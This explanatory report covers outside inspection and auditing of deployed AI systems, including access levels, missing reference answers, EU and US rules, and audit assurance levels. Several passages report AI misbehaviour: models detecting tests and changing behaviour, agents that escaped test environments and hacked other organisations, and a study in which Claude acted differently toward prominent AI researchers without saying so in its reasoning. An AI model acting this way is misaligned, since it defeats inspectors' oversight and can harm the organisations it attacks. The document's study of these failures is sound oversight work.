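# Independent Inspection of Deployed AI Systems and Comparison Between Systems to Detect Errors

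## What does it mean to inspect a deployed AI system from outside?

In an independent inspection of a deployed AI system, someone who neither built nor runs the system looks for its errors while people are relying on it. One method is cross-system comparison, in which the inspector gives two or more systems the same case, or matches their records of it, and studies where they differ. Outside checks are routine in older industries. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

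The errors can be plain. An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. When a procurement agency in Ontario gave competing vendors the same two simulated consultations, 12 of the 20 products that won approval recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

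### The model and the system around it

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using data until the function turns inputs into useful outputs. A language model has learned to predict text, which enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and write. People usually encounter a model as part of a deployed system, which also includes the software, data, settings and people involved in its use. A deployed AI scribe includes a microphone, a speech recogniser, a language model, standing instructions on what a note should look like, and a doctor who is supposed to read the draft before signing it. It also connects to the electronic health record, the digital file that holds a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and notes. A fault in any of these parts can put the same wrong sentence in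 the note.

A deployed AI system can get worse while its model stays the same. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks that the work of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, had deteriorated. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three changes in the product. None of them altered the model's weights, so an inspector who studied only the weights would have missed the problem. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. On April 16, it added an instruction to be less wordy, which it withdrew four days later because coding quality had suffered. Each change reached a different share of users on a different schedule, which made the overall decline look vague and patchy. Anthropic wrote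 that neither internal use of the product nor its test suites reproduced the problems at first.

### Tests before release and inspection in service

Developers usually test a system before release, often on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Inspection in service begins later, once a system is in at least partial working operation. This distinction comes from *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The report notes that most release tests take place under controlled conditions, and that an AI system can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Even a clean test result therefore shows only a sample of what the system may do.

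Some errors appear only with kinds of input that the tests never contained. A model trained on scans from one hospital's machines may misread scans from another's. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes how incoming data shift over time, and how users change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs or use it in ways nobody planned. Settings also change, as they did in Claude Code. Data feeds go wrong too. If a laboratory starts to report a blood value in a different unit, the model will calculate correctly from a wrong number. Links to other software add further faults, such as a correct dose entered in the wrong field of the health record. Vadlamani and colleagues list failures of data collection and integration among the reasons a model's benchmark score gives such a narrow view of the system.

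The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than a hundred experts, similarly concluded that current tests often fail to predict real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. Some models can also now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A more thorough release test may not help much with such a model, unless the model cannot recognise it as a test.

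*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI health-care tools on the US Food and Drug Administration's register. Only 9% of the tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Audits, evaluations, and who carries them out

Evaluation is the broadest word for this work. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. An audit is narrower. It is a systematic examination, based on evidence, that assures other people that stated information is accurate or that a system meets given standards.

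An auditor needs those standards in advance, as the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts, shows. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was unfair to Black defendants because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied that COMPAS met another definition of fairness, calibration, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending regardless of race. Vadlamani and colleagues use the case to show that two analyses of the same data can reach conflicting conclusions when nobody has settled the criterion.

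Monitoring is measurement that continues or repeats while the system is in service. It is necessary because audits go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to the model, the surrounding software or users' habits can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

How far outsiders can trust a result depends partly on who produced it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such work, classifies examinations by the examiner's interest. A first-party examination is done by the provider, or by an outside consultant under the provider's control. A second-party examination is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. ISO/IEC also includes consumer groups and regulators in this category, whatever legal powers they hold. A third-party examination is done by a body that is independent of the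 provider and has no user's interest in the product.

Writers on AI have not kept to this scheme. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes a consulting firm under contract to the developer as a second party, and only an organisation with no such contract as a third party. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) limits "second party" to contractual counterparties, such as a public body buying the product, and those they hire. It also notes that some people would call a consultant paid by the developer a third party, while others would deny that a paid consultant provides external oversight at all. The same consultant could therefore be a first, second or third party, depending on the document. In the strictest sense, which is also the closest to ISO/IEC's, a third-party audit is an examination against stated criteria by a body independent of both the developer and the customer. "Inspector" is a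 broader term for any person, body or AI system that examines a deployed system it neither built nor runs.

The labels matter because first-party work tends to stop before release. Deb Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, argued in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) that companies usually audit an algorithm before it goes into use and rarely publish what they find. After release, companies can still run A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) classes these tests as internal and incident reporting as an external method that also draws on real use.

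### How much an inspector can see

With black-box access, the minimum for an inspection, an inspector can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the inspector can also examine the model's weights and internal activity. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe intermediate levels of access, such as seeing the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test findings. Brundage and colleagues add system logs, meeting minutes, user complaints and interviews with staff.

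In practice, access tends to depend on role. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and outside researchers and users have only black-box access.

Casper and colleagues object to relying on black-box access because there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the findings depend on which ones the inspector thinks of. The inspector also cannot examine the system's components separately, so a filter that blocks bad answers may conceal a model that keeps producing them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the indispensable minimum because outputs are concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. The two positions are compatible, but for a deployed system it also matters which interface the inspector queries. The faults in Claude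 Code did not affect the interface through which other software reaches Anthropic's models, so queries through that interface would not have revealed them. A dated list of changes to the product's settings, which is outside-the-box material, would at least have helped an inspector decide where to look.

Logs exist only if somebody decided to keep them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures, operating conditions and exposure (roughly, how much the system has been used) may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. Participants at the NIST workshops said that even existing logs may be scattered across the separate machines and services that make up one product.

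### The missing reference answer

Even with full access to a system, an inspector faces the harder problem of knowing whether a given output is wrong. This requires a reference answer, often called ground truth, which is the answer treated as correct when scoring the system. In a hypothetical example, an AI tool reads 1,000 head scans and flags those on which it finds bleeding. A panel of specialists then establishes which patients really had a bleed, so the inspector can check the tool's results against the panel's findings.

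| | Bleeding | No bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the scan | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Tool does not flag it | 4 | 896 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The tool fails to flag 4 bleeds (misses) and flags 64 scans without a bleed (false alarms). Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that the tool catches, which is 36 out of 40, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, which is 36 out of 100, or 36%. Accuracy alone would obscure these differences, because the tool is correct on 932 of 1,000 scans, while a tool that never flagged anything would be correct on 960.

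Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. In a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 have a bleed, the same tool would catch 9 of them and raise about 66 false alarms, so only 12% of its flags would be right. The same arithmetic applies to inspection, where the condition is an error by the AI system and the flag comes from the inspector's method.

In live use there is usually no panel, so nobody can fill in the table. Dolin and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, describe reference answers after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A biopsy result may take weeks. If a clinic keeps no recording of a consultation, the only check on the scribe's note is the memory of the two people in the room. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

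Inspectors can get around this difficulty by obtaining reference answers for a sample of cases. If specialists review only the 100 flagged scans, they can calculate the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity, because the misses are all among the 900 scans that the tool did not flag. If they draw 100 of those 900 at random, the chance that the sample contains none of the 4 misses is about 62%. Finding rare errors therefore requires large samples, and specialists' time is expensive. For this reason, Dolin and colleagues call for "label-efficient" methods, which are statistical tests that need few expert answers. They would also test separately whether the incoming data have changed and whether the system's performance has fallen, since the data can change without harming performance.

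The alternative is to compare the system with something else that handled the same case, such as a second AI system, a radiologist who read the same scan, or a pharmacy's record of the same prescription. A case on which the two disagree is called a discrepancy. In a review called adjudication, someone, usually an expert, decides which side is right. Experts then spend their time on cases where there is already a reason to suspect an error.

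Disagreement can also signal that a model as a whole is performing worse. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, an algorithm that uses disagreement to detect when new data are degrading a model's performance, without needing reference answers for those data. It was effective on several image and health-care datasets, although its detection rate varied from run to run and its statistical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions. Such an algorithm can alert a hospital that a model's performance has dropped, but it doesn't identify which patients' results are wrong. Case-by-case comparison does identify individual patients, but only when the two sides differ. If both make a shared error, such as missing the same bleed, there is no discrepancy and the scan never reaches the expert.

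## Who may examine a deployed AI system?

Anyone can open a chatbot account and ask questions. To see more than the answers, an inspector needs either the company's permission or a legal power to inspect without it. Some of these powers let officials enter a building and copy files, while others only let them ask for documents and report a company's refusal. Several widely publicised duties will not take effect for years or are not binding on anyone. The table shows the status of the main AI-specific measures in early December 2026.

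| Measure | Who examines | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | European Commission | Yes, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as hiring | Mostly national authorities | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | National authorities and notified bodies | From 2 August 2028 |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | No |
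| Illinois audit requirement | An auditor the company hires | From 1 January 2028 |
| Proposals in the US Congress | Varies | No, none is law |

Older laws on medical devices, public spending and government records give other inspectors a way in, and those laws already apply.

### Regulators in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, or is a safety component of certain products that need outside approval. General-purpose models are the large models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that other companies use to build products.

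National market surveillance authorities, the kind of office that takes unsafe toys and appliances off sale, supervise most high-risk systems. *Article 74* of the Act entitles them to full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. To get source code, an authority must make a reasoned request, show that it needs the code to assess conformity, and have found that tests and the provider's documents do not settle the matter. Regulation 2019/1020, part of general EU product law, also lets an authority inspect premises unannounced, buy a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. Buying an AI product this way might only require a subscription, and the provider would have no chance to prepare a special version for the inspector.

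However, the authorities have few requirements to enforce yet for high-risk systems. The main obligations were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. According to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the main reasons were late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up their authorities.

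Systems already in use may be exempt from the new requirements for even longer. If a provider lawfully put one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers update AI products constantly, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant. A new standing instruction like the one that degraded Claude Code might well not count.

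Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that a government designates to check products against EU rules. The manufacturer pays them. Annex VII of the AI Act gives a notified body access to training data and, as a last resort, to the trained model and its parameters. But few high-risk systems will go through this procedure. According to the Council of the EU text, the designation of notified bodies currently concerns only biometric systems, such as face recognition, among the listed uses. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, assesses its own product.

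The European Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access the Commission can order: source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. Evaluators may receive all the access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which stops the provider from learning the tests. These formal powers cover most of what Casper and colleagues argued a rigorous audit needs.

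The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the examination. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contract with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to a particular expert. In an urgent case, if the Commission sees a risk of serious damage to health or safety and an apparent breach of the Act, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

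The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Under those powers, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover and order it to withdraw a model. Refusing a request for information can be enough for a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

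Article 92 of the Act also limits these powers to evaluations that check a provider's compliance when its documents are insufficient, or that investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. A doctor's complaint that an AI scribe confuses two drug names would not normally justify an evaluation.

That complaint concerns a deployed system, and which authority supervises a system depends on who built it and who built its underlying model. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, has sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the model, including ChatGPT. The exceptions are regulated products such as medical devices and several uses in policing, finance and the courts. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a small firm builds a scribe on a model from OpenAI, a national authority supervises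 the scribe while the Commission supervises the model. If an error comes from the way the two interact, each office might have only part of the evidence.

Within its jurisdiction, the AI Office can compel companies to provide information. It can first send a simple request, which a company may decline, although a misleading answer can still lead to a fine. If the Office issues a formal decision, the company must answer. Its officials can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If someone obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office can also order a company to keep data and documents.

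The first serious test of the Commission's powers may come from incidents that happened before deployment. In summer 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations. The Commission requested information from both companies in October. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet announced a formal investigation, but Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January.

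The Act exempts research, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission's authority would depend on whether a model was in testing or in service when it caused the damage.

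### Medical device regulators

Until August 2028, outside inspection of medical AI in the EU rests mainly on the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher under that law, so a notified body must certify it before sale. The notified body must then audit the manufacturer at least once a year and make at least one unannounced visit every five years. National authorities can also inspect the manufacturer and its suppliers without notice and, where necessary, the facilities of professional users, including hospitals. Inspections at a hospital may reveal faults in local settings and data feeds that would not show up at the manufacturer's office.

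In the United States, section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators enter places where companies make or hold medical devices, and examine records there. Refusing them is an offence. Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. For some higher-risk devices, the FDA can order the manufacturer to study the product after it goes on sale. Since a quality rule took effect in February 2026, investigators can also read companies' internal audit reports, which were previously exempt.

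An FDA inspection of this kind usually focuses on how the manufacturer handles design changes, complaints and corrections. Investigators do not normally test the software on new patient cases to find errors. The FDA's authority is also limited to devices, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded much administrative and record-keeping software from that category. American vendors of AI scribes generally treat their products as outside the device category.

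The UK treats scribes differently. In April 2025, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, published guidance on what it calls ambient scribing. Under the guidance, a product that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device and needs at least class I registration with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Class I is the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers generally declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. The MHRA learns from registration who is responsible for the scribe, but a scribe can be registered without anyone outside the company having compared its notes with what patients and doctors said.

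Once a product counts as a medical device, the MHRA has legal power over its maker. Under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, it can serve notices that demand information, require compliance with the rules or suspend supply. Ignoring such a notice is a criminal offence. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents in Great Britain within 15 days, or sooner after a death. Like the American rules, these reporting rules depend on somebody noticing that the software contributed to the harm.

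### Public auditors

National and regional audit offices have a statutory right to examine how governments spend money, and that spending increasingly includes AI. Ontario's Auditor General Act, for example, entitles the office that made the AI scribe findings to free access to the records of ministries and Crown agencies, so it can compel officials to produce the scoring sheets from a procurement. That right does not cover a private vendor's model weights unless the government holds them or has secured access by contract.

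A national audit office can find failings in the algorithms its government uses. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that only three of the nine met all its basic requirements. The other six had failings such as poor control over the algorithm's performance or weak protection against unauthorised access. All nine were in use, so the auditors examined how they actually operated as well as the promises made at purchase.

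Public auditors can rarely order anyone to turn a system off. They report to a parliament and recommend changes, so their influence depends on publicity and on legislators who follow up. They also choose their own subjects, so they are among the few inspectors who can investigate an ordinary error in a public service without waiting for a disaster.

### Auditors hired by the company

A company can invite an auditor to examine its AI system at any time. The auditor's rights then come from a contract whose terms the company decides. The White House and Illinois have both built on this arrangement, but only Illinois has made it a legal duty.

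On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text commits the companies to "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board then evaluates the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. Its text says that turning the steps into law over time may make sense.

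The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

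The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The listed commitments also do not specify what standard an auditor should apply, how much of a company's systems it may see, what ties to the company would disqualify it, or whether its findings will be made public. Two signatories could give their auditors entirely different tasks and both meet the commitments. The White House statement, which appears in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives some idea of what the audits are intended to cover. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording fits the summer's hacking incidents much better than a wrong diagnosis or an invented prescription.

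Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York have similar laws on transparency and incident reporting but do not require an audit. The Illinois requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

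The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* settles several matters that the accord leaves open. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but not on terms that depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published in redacted form. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

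This duty will be binding, although the penalties are modest. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum first penalty would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

The audit also covers only whether the company has complied with the Act's section on managing catastrophic risk. The Act counts an incident as catastrophic only if that single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, and involves a model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to build a biological weapon or evading control. A developer could pass every year even if its model put the wrong drug into thousands of medical notes.

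It is also unclear who will carry out the audits. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that the Act describes "a profession that does not exist". The Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accountancy, which has had such standards for decades. Auditors of frontier AI developers, those with the most capable models, have about a year to agree on an equivalent.

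New York City has more experience with requiring audits of systems in use. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools influence hiring enough to be covered. As a result, outsiders could not tell which employers were exempt and which were ignoring the law.

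Congress has not passed any audit requirement for AI developers. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft for comment rather than a numbered bill. Under the draft, licensed independent verification organisations would examine developers, checking their compliance and judging whether their precautions are adequate. The draft defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Judging this is very different from checking whether a company followed its own procedures, and two competent auditors could easily disagree. The draft also includes a section on the "federalization" of state laws on model development, which could put the Illinois audit in doubt.

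Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major newer proposals, none of which had become law as of 4 December. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

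### Government institutes with voluntary access

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced models but do not regulate them. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both get access through agreements with developers. A developer can decline, or it can grant more access than it would give an outside researcher, including access to unreleased models.

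The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would write the American centre into law but would not change this very much. The centre's duties would include developing guidelines using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information" and reports from the licensed auditors. Under that provision, a developer could still withhold anything the auditors had not put in their reports.

### Researchers and journalists without permission

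Researchers who have no agreement with a company can test its product as customers, but only for as long as the company lets them. Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering, attempts to get around safety filters, or large-scale automated querying. A researcher testing whether a chatbot can be persuaded to give dangerous medical advice may have to break those terms, and the company can close the account halfway through the study.

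Researchers' risk of prosecution in the United States has fallen somewhat. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes access to a computer without authorisation, and researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms might count. Some who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination with fake profiles brought a case, *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), in which a federal court held that violating such terms was not alone a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Companies can still sue for breach of contract or suspend accounts.

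In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues asked companies to make two commitments to researchers who evaluate or red team their systems (red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they worked in good faith and followed rules on disclosing their findings. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts for the same work, with independent reviewers or a proper appeals process to decide who qualifies. Some companies already ran access programmes for researchers, but the companies chose the participants and could favour people unlikely to embarrass them.

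Someone who wants bomb-making instructions could falsely claim to be a researcher. The proposal tries to address this by making protection depend on how people behave, such as whether they report a flaw to the company before publishing it. Companies could still block harmful outputs. Protected researchers would have only the access that customers have, but they wouldn't have to fear losing it for examining the system closely.

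When a public body uses the system, journalists can sometimes get data without going through the company. ProPublica used a public-records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with later arrests, without needing the developer's formula. The records law required the sheriff's office to release the scores, but it would not have applied to a private employer using the tool. In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets a regulator require the very largest online platforms to give data to approved researchers. That law does not cover an AI scribe in a small clinic.

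### Public or private inspectors?

Other industries have faced the choice between government inspectors and privately hired ones for decades. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mainly in the United States, including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, approval of medical software, and audits of company accounts. It splits each audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence, and examines who performs each step.

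Public bodies did more where the possible harm to outsiders was high and hard to predict, where checking a company's claims was expensive, and where the information was sensitive. Aviation regulators are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, such as phones, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body supervises them. Government involvement also rose with market concentration, which Stein and colleagues measured with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal firms.

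Based on this pattern, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could handle security audits, reviews of company governance and black-box tests, under public supervision. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for auditing.

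Nine cases provide limited evidence, and the comparison describes who does the auditing without measuring how well it works. Governments may have adopted these arrangements for political or historical reasons. The recommendation assumes that a regime works when the auditor suits the type of risk, which is plausible but comes from earlier theory.

The industry argues that mandatory audits cost money and take staff time, and that without agreed standards, a company may be paying for a signature that means little. Differing state laws add to the burden. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies on compliance, describe an "emerging patchwork" of requirements, and the Trump administration has strongly opposed any state regulation of AI developers. More broadly, the administration argues against slowing AI development. On the day of the accord, Trump said that he would never "stifle" the technology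 and that the United States was ahead of China. Companies also worry that each additional outsider with access to a model's weights could leak them.

The objection about standards is strong for now, and Illinois partly concedes it by setting a late start date. The objection will weaken as auditors gain experience, which will happen faster if companies are required to hire them. The cost objection depends on who has to pay, and the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue exempts small companies. Secrecy is a weaker reason for having no inspection at all. In the nine regimes, governments tended to be more involved in audits when the information was sensitive, so other industries with secrets to protect have tended to admit public inspectors.

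## What does an outside inspector need to reach a sound conclusion?

To reach a sound conclusion, an outside inspector needs enough access to test the company's claims, enough independence to report bad news, the competence to recognise a fault, and the freedom to publish the findings. Strength in one of these rarely makes up for weakness in another. An inspector with every legal right to examine a system can still reach the wrong conclusion about it, and an expert who has signed a restrictive contract may find a serious fault but be unable to warn the people who use the system.

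### Access

Suppose an inspector with black-box access plays 1,000 simulated consultations to an AI scribe and finds no wrong drug in any of the notes. If the scribe's true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is below 5% when p is above about 0.3%, so the inspector can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than that. (In general, after n tests with no errors, the upper limit is about 3/n.) If clinics use the scribe for 100,000 consultations a day, up to 300 notes a day could still name the wrong drug. The test would miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 notes about nine times out of ten.

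Even this modest conclusion assumes that the simulated consultations resemble real ones. An outsider doesn't know how often patients mumble, interrupt or bring a relative who answers for them, because the vendor and the clinics hold the usage records. Black-box access is therefore much better for proving that an error exists than for proving that it is rare. The inspector also can't examine the scribe's components separately, so it is hard to tell whether a later fix removed the cause of an error or only hid it.

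Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit supports. The levels run from time-limited audits of one system to continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Reliance on the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Heavy: the company supplies much of the information | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
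| AAL-2 | The system and wider risks across the company | Less: the auditor sees more non-public material | Proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | The auditor takes few claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same full range | The auditor can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

Auditors' access should grow with the level of assurance, and may include a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team could read very sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. Brundage and colleagues would schedule audits according to how fast the subject of the audit changes. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as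 governance periodically, return after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily. They would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer applied.

If AAL-1 is the best that auditors currently achieve, anyone who reads an audit today still relies heavily on what the company chose to tell the auditor. Stating the level would at least make that obvious. Without a stated level, a hospital manager could easily mistake a two-week review of one product for approval of the whole vendor.

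### When the model recognises the inspector

More access doesn't help much if the system behaves differently for an inspector than for everybody else. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment on this by researchers working with Transluce, a non-profit AI lab. They gave Anthropic's Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, 70 from each of four groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude saw each user's email address and a short memory file with a name and occupation, much as it would in Claude Code.

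It then did four kinds of task. It chose an action in an ethical dilemma and stated how confident it was that it would really act that way, estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions, graded answers out of 10, and responded to borderline harmful requests.

Claude's confidence in its own conduct was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with well-known AI people than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving the exam questions was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 lower on a 10-point scale. It was also 10 points more likely to reason before responding to a borderline request, but no more likely to refuse. The differences were much larger for some individuals. Claude's confidence fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character. Claude was 7.3 points less likely than average to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, and 14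 points more likely than average to treat the linguist Emily Bender's as suspicious.

Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell's identity with ordinary ones on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell's identity in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. It is becoming harder for an inspector to catch this effect by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30% of its reasoning records. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%, although their behaviour still shifted.

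An inspector who announces a visit and logs in with a work account from a well-known safety organisation may therefore see a slightly more cautious model than a nurse would. A shift of one or two points would not hide a scribe that regularly gets drug names wrong. It matters more when the inspector is looking for rare misconduct or relying on the model's own account of what it would do. The experiment did not measure whether models do ordinary work more accurately for important people. As a simple precaution, an inspector can run the same tests under ordinary and official identities and compare the results, where the law allows purchases under a cover identity.

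Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, would sample a model's behavior when it has no sign of being watched. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real interactions does not let inspectors anticipate new problems. Samples of real use are better evidence about errors that patients or customers already face, while deliberate tests can find some errors before they affect anyone.

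### Independence

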